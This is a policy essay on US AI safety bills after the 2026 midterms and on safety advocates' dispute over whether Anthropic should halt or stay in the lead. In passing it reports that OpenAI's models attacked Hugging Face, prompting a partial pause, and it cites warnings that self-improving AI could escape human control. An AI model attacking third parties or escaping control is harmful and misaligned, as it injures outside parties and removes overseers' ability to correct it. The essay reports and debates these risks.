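The SAFE AI Act also includes civil penalties and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A company in Hugging Face's position is an example of such a third party.

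Liability and state enforcement matter more because all three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary works for Trump and could decline to use the power to block a model. If the final law let them sue, a state attorney general or a company that had suffered damage could go to court without the secretary's permission. The Senate could refuse to confirm a nominee who opposed the law, but it could not force a confirmed official to act.

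The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill was signed. If Trump signed it in July 2027, those measures would take effect in January 2029, the month he leaves office, so the next administration would carry out most of the law.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill among lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Hashim called the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER bill and said it could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today. That criticism weakens Anthropic's case that it wants strict rules for itself, since in July the company asked for the government to have the power to slow or block such releases.

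### What Trump might sign

The White House has accepted more government involvement since the spring, but it has not endorsed binding rules. In June it was skeptical of any bill that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Days earlier, Trump had signed an order for federal agencies to review new frontier models, but only if the companies agreed, Roll Call reported. Even voluntary review was a change. Before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, the administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to preempt state safety laws, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

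The administration has since become more demanding. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalize the administration's current approach to releases. Trump might therefore accept a law that requires approval. Or he might prefer the current arrangement, because a law would limit his discretion and let courts review his decisions.

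State laws may be the harder subject. Trump has asked Congress to preempt them, but all three bills would leave stronger state laws in force. Jacobs calls her bill "a floor – not a ceiling". If a federal law gave companies 72 hours to report an accident, for example, a state could still require a report within 24 hours.

Bullock considered the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan the best federal framework proposed until then, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws made it harmful overall. Democrats now have less reason to accept preemption in exchange for federal safety rules, because state laws will survive if Democrats do nothing. The industry has more reason to compromise, since without a federal law it will face a growing number of state laws.

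Technology companies are still asking for a single national rulebook on AI. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argued for one after the industry lost fights over preemption in the Senate and Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A compromise might preempt state laws only on subjects that the federal law regulates strictly. Brad Carson of Public First has said that a comprehensive federal law could include preemption.

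### Republicans who want AI rules

Several Republicans have proposed AI rules. In September, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana was preparing a bill to require an AI kill switch. Senators expected none of these proposals to advance soon, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

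Neither Hawley nor Kennedy was up for election in 2026, so the next Senate should include at least two of the four Republicans Democrats need. But a senator who wants a kill switch may oppose licensing or new liability. A narrow bill on kill switches or incident reports could therefore reach 60 votes more easily than any of the three main bills.

Maloy's reasons for supporting the SAFE AI Act may appeal to other Republicans. She said the bill would give companies clear rules, have outsiders check their work and leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Many Republicans defend state authority on other subjects, so the room for state safeguards could attract some of them, even though it makes the bill less attractive to Trump. Public First had spent money to support Maloy, but this does not show that the spending changed her position.

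Representative Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the House kill switch bill, wrote in Transformer that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Trahan argued in the same series that Democrats should not wait until 2028 to act.

### Forecasts after the election

Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the election result made strong AI legislation more likely. The bills published since then suggest that Congress will at least debate such legislation. In June, the leading House draft would have overridden state laws for three years, but by December none of the main bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

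It is less clear that the shift makes a law more likely. The July FRONTIER bill had three sponsors from each party. The revised version is stronger on state laws, but no Republican has formally signed on to it or to MONITOR. Democrats may have written these bills as opening positions for negotiations with Republicans. If Democrats refuse to weaken them, the bills could pass the House easily but fail in the Senate or be vetoed.

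The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is wary of regulation. Its paper *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner and Huddleston, 2026) separates AI's role in the campaign, voters' decisions about AI, and the effect of the results on policy debates. The distinction matters for forecasts because Democratic chairs can investigate AI companies even if AI changed few votes, and 40 local victories for opponents of data centers do not add Senate votes for testing AI models.

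A serious accident could change the forecast more than the election did. Mythos and the Hugging Face attack had already influenced politicians who had shown little interest in AI safety. In July, Trahan urged Congress to act before the next major incident, according to Capitol Releases. Without another shock, the most likely results in 2027 are investigations, a House vote on a strong bill and an effort to find a narrower one that Trump would sign.

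### The states and their new governors

States will continue to write most AI rules while Congress negotiates. New York's amended RAISE Act and Colorado's milder replacement law take effect in January. Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in California, and Jared Polis, who signed the Colorado law, leave office that month because of term limits. Legislators in California and Colorado could try again to pass stricter rules, although the new governors may face the same pressure from companies.

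The most important changes to data center policy may come from the new Democratic governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, who all took a hard line in their campaigns. They generally could not impose a lasting statewide moratorium without a new law, but they can veto new tax breaks for data centers and tell state agencies to examine permits more closely.

Some governors have more power than others over electricity, which data centers need in large quantities. In Texas and Ohio, the governor appoints the state's utility regulators, who can influence how data centers connect to the grid and how much they pay for it. In Georgia, voters elect the regulators, so the governor has less control.

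A moratorium would mainly affect projects that do not yet have permits. Operating data centers would keep running, and developers could usually finish those under construction. Developers could also move some of the blocked projects to other states, so the country would lose less capacity than the state with the moratorium.

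## The dispute among AI safety advocates over strategy

A week after the election, AI safety advocates disagreed over whether to persuade AI companies to stop making their models more capable or to keep the companies they consider most responsible in the lead. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the November 10 issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, described this dispute and analyzed the midterms. It pointed out that a smaller share of voters in the exit poll had cited AI data centers than other factors such as government corruption, the cost of living and the war in Iran.

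The Center for AI Safety is itself a party to the dispute. On November 18, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined a "rare coalition" in signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that the Center had led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed.

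Much of the argument is about Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded developer and gave Public First's nonprofit $40 million. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

### The people and their positions

The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. It also says the company has quietly weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". It rejects the idea that Anthropic should lead but does not ask any company to stop.

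On the day the statement appeared, Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, pleaded with everyone building frontier AI to halt in *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026). The next day Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory of the statement, published *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* under his online name (So8res, 2026). He argued that Anthropic was not behaving sensibly even by its own leaders' view of the danger.

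Anthropic is the main organization pursuing the other strategy, and a critic has given a detailed account of the case for it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long post published on the forum LessWrong on November 29, CA23 (2026) set out six arguments in the company's favor before arguing against its plan. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position somewhere in between. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

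Dividing the advocates into two camps is a simplification. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies, and even the two camps here agree on a good deal. In June, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered a proposal by Anthropic for the whole industry to slow down together. According to *AI leaders call for a slowdown* (Foster, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September essay that AI was advancing at an unsafe pace. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it, as one of three things that safe development depends on. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself.

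So the live disagreement is about what a careful company should do while its competitors have not agreed to slow down.

### The two arguments

Ralston's case for stopping runs as follows:

1. Companies are trying to build AI that rapidly improves itself, and the result could be too powerful for people to understand, test or control.
2. Nobody knows how to align such models reliably, meaning to make them pursue the goals people intend, so nobody can be sure how they will act.
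3. If people lose control, they may never get it back.
4. Developers should therefore have clear evidence of safety before they go further. They have nothing close to it, so they should stop.

The case for staying in the lead starts from a different premise:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not a careful company takes part.
2. A careful company is more likely to build it safely.
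3. If that company is ahead, it can pause at the most dangerous point and spend its lead on safety research.
4. Commercial success also gives it influence over policy and over its rivals' standards.
5. It should therefore stay ahead, at least until an agreement binds everyone.

According to CA23, Anthropic plans to let AI finish improving itself after the pause and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a single action meant to end the danger from other AI projects. This is an inference from the company's behavior and could be wrong.

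### How dangerous the next models are

The first argument depends on a high estimate of the danger, and some support for that estimate comes from inside the industry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, saying that AI could cause human extinction. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz, posting as Zvi (2026), thought superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, though he added that they might not.

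Someone who accepts all this could still support having a careful company in the lead. Mowshowitz argues that the verdict on Anthropic depends on how hard the safety problem is. If solving it mostly takes concern for safety and very good operations, Anthropic could plausibly succeed. If it is much harder, "things look rather grim for everyone", whoever is ahead. CA23 concedes that Anthropic's strategy might be the best one if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible. The leading company's care therefore matters most when the problem is serious but solvable with methods like Anthropic's.

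Ralston argues that not knowing whether the models will take control is a reason to wait, because the mistake could be permanent. An obvious objection is that advanced AI could save lives that would be lost during a delay. He replies that specialized systems, such as DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold and self-driving cars, can bring many of those benefits, and that society has barely begun to use the models it already has. This suggests that a halt would sacrifice fewer benefits, but how many fewer depends on whether specialized systems can do most of what people hope for from general ones.

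### Whether a halt would hold

A company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful competitor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had by then signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow development. Amodei and Pachocki both signed it.

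An agreement would have to overcome the same incentives. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought these incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI by late September, but talks fall far short of a halt in which each country can verify that the other has stopped.

A badly designed pause could also make things worse, as Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, explained in a 2023 essay, *We're not ready*. If a government banned large training runs but let companies keep improving their algorithms and buying chips, they could use all the accumulated improvements and chips at once when the ban ended. Progress could then be much faster than without a ban. Rules that rely on companies' honesty are also risky because the people most worried about AI might leave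 the field to those least worried.

Supporters of a halt can answer part of this objection by broadening the pause. Abdul El-Sayed's proposal, for example, would stop the construction of new AI data centers as well as training. Supporters can also point to OpenAI, which paused parts of its frontier development after its models attacked Hugging Face. That pause shows that a leading company can stop some of its work without a treaty, but it was temporary and is little evidence of whether rivals would join a longer one.

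Soares argues that a company that builds a dangerous technology because it could do so more safely than others must do everything in its power to "change the circumstances" that supposedly leave it no choice. He does not claim to know whether building it is moral. In its defense, Anthropic could cite its proposal for a collective slowdown and Amodei's essay. Soares's counterexample is a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei turned to Coxon's concerns and said they were not mainly about Anthropic, a claim Coxon disavowed almost immediately.

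### What a careful company in the lead can change

Pausing at the right moment requires a lead long enough to be useful. An older Astral Codex Ten essay, *Pause For Thought*, called this a "surgical pause" and noted that a single leading lab could in theory carry one out without an agreement, although an agreement would provide more time.

CA23 first objects that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month. If its rivals keep working, Anthropic would lose that lead by pausing any longer, so safety research that needs a year would get less than a twelfth of that time. Defenders of the strategy can reply that even a short lead helps if rivals agree to pause too, but the plan would then depend on the same cooperation that they doubt when others propose a halt.

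Anthropic's effect on its rivals is also uncertain. CA23 acknowledges that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, and that its models misbehave less in everyday use than OpenAI's. But a strong competitor can also push other companies to develop AI faster. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up its research.

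A calculation with invented numbers shows how these two effects compete. Suppose a catastrophe is 20 percent likely if a careless company builds superintelligence first, and 10 percent likely if a careful one does. If a careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20 percent to 15. Now suppose the added competition leads both companies to cut corners, which raises their risks by half, to 30 and 15 percent. The overall risk is then 22.5 percent, higher than if the careful company had stayed out. With these starting numbers, joining increases the overall risk if it raises both companies' risks by more than a third.

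### Whether ties to a company weaken its critics

The MisAnthropic Statement says that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. If that is right, advocates who work for the company or take its money help it look safer than it is. They also have a personal reason to soften their criticism.

The best reply is that people close to a company can influence it and the government in ways outsiders cannot. One argument CA23 lists for Anthropic is that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Hundreds of people have also openly criticized their industry by signing the petition while still working at AI companies, and OpenAI's staff helped persuade Greg Brockman to stop funding Leading the Future. Coxon, however, gave his warning when he left.

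Anthropic's influence is useful to safety advocates only if the company uses it for rules they want, and its draft bill is a poor example of that. Mowshowitz considered the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was clearly better than no bill, because it would have preempted so much state law.

### Money tied to an AI company

Public First has accepted gifts from Anthropic and campaign money from the company's employees. Refusing the gifts would have cost the group a large part of its budget.

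Gage quotes the Guardrails Alliance as saying its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic", yet some of its donors work at AI companies. The goal and the donations are compatible if the group objects to money that serves a company's interests but not to donations that employees make because of their own beliefs. This distinction is less clear for employees who own shares, because their wealth depends on the company's success.

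Disclosure has also been a concern. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that the actual source of the super PACs' money was not yet public.

The MisAnthropic Statement takes no position on whether advocates should accept the company's money. Its signatories could believe that Public First should return the gifts, or that a dangerous company's money is well spent on regulating it. Anthropic's draft bill is a practical test of Public First's independence, because the network opposes preemption unless Congress replaces state laws with stronger safeguards.

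### Joining forces with opponents of data centers

Gage divides the groups that spent against the industry into two factions. The "AI Safety" faction, which includes Public First, believes advanced AI could be catastrophic. The "AI Populists", represented by the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. People who live near a proposed data center may care only about their electricity bills.

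People who oppose data centers for other reasons can still be useful allies for someone who wants AI development to slow down, because less computing power could mean slower progress. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in US data center capacity, Hashim reported.

But such an alliance could end as soon as a developer offers to pay for power lines and water. It could also push construction abroad, which is why Scott Wiener, who wants to slow self-improving AI, opposed a national moratorium. El-Sayed took the opposite view and put both demands in one platform. Tomorrow Together also backs candidates who want to regulate both AI and data centers. The reported topics of Public First's candidate questionnaire do not include data centers, so its view of such an alliance is unclear. The Center for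 AI Safety's newsletter began its election report with the data center votes and treated them as good news, but that does not amount to proposing an alliance.

The Center has already worked with people whose goals differ from its own. Signers of its statement include the climate activist Bill McKibben and Guillaume Verdon, who became known online for arguing that AI should advance faster. Tim Estes, chairman of Alliance for a Better Future, also signed. The conservative coalition says it wants tougher AI rules, and his signature fits that aim better than the "pro-AI" label Gage gives the super PAC of the same name.

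A coalition this broad can agree that one company does not deserve its reputation, but it would have much more trouble agreeing on a law because Verdon is unlikely to support a halt.

### One party or both

In 2024, when Trump chose JD Vance, a skeptic of AI regulation, as his running mate, the Center's AI Safety Newsletter argued that AI safety should remain bipartisan. Public First built its network on the same idea. According to Gage, the populist groups want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry.

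The November results appeared to favor the populists. The Democrats that Public First supported won, including Brian Poindexter in Ohio's 7th district and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania's 7th. Most of the Republicans it supported lost, including Alex Mealer in Texas's 9th and Carlos De La Cruz in Texas's 35th. Gage concluded that the network's strategy of backing Republicans had not worked in 2026.

She also credits the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together with defeating all 11 of their targets. That total counts Jon Husted twice, because both groups opposed him. Of the ten people targeted, nine were Republicans running in a year that favored Democrats. The Guardrails Alliance also opposed Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, which shows that it will oppose a Democrat it considers too close to the industry.

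Advocates still have reason to work with both parties despite the lost races, because a bill needs support from at least four Republican senators and Trump can veto it. Public First supported Celeste Maloy, the one Republican behind the SAFE AI Act. Relying on Democrats alone is also a problem because they disagree about AI. Irwin and colleagues expect the party to fracture over it, since many different types of Democrats won.

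Before the election, the policy writer Anton Leicht had raised the related question of whether to accept an imperfect compromise or wait for a Democratic Congress. In Hashim's summary, Leicht argued that passing a House bill known as GAAIA would start building the federal institutions that AI regulation needs, while waiting for something better would use up time that advocates might not have. Voters have since chosen a Democratic Congress, but no such bill has become law, so the delay that worried Leicht continues.

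After the election, Public First's co-founder Brad Carson said that "we showed our might". It is unclear from this remark whether the network will keep dividing its money between the parties, which may depend on its goal. Supporting Republicans makes most sense if the network wants a law while Trump is president, but if it expects no law before 2029, it has more reason to concentrate on helping Democrats win the presidency.

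### What the election can settle

Before the election, safety groups insisted that AI would influence how people voted, and industry groups accused them of preparing to take credit for other people's victories. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, thought the truth lay somewhere in between. When a New York Times/Siena poll asked people in an open-ended question what issue mattered most to their vote, fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers.

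El-Sayed won a Senate seat in a closely contested state after calling for a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, so a candidate can call for a halt and still win. The results cannot show whether the ban would be wise, because that depends on how dangerous the next models will be, whether China would respect an agreement, and how long Anthropic's lead is.

The new Congress could use its subpoena power to learn more about some of these questions than the election revealed. Companies' internal records could change minds on either side, for instance if they showed that the leading companies are only weeks apart.
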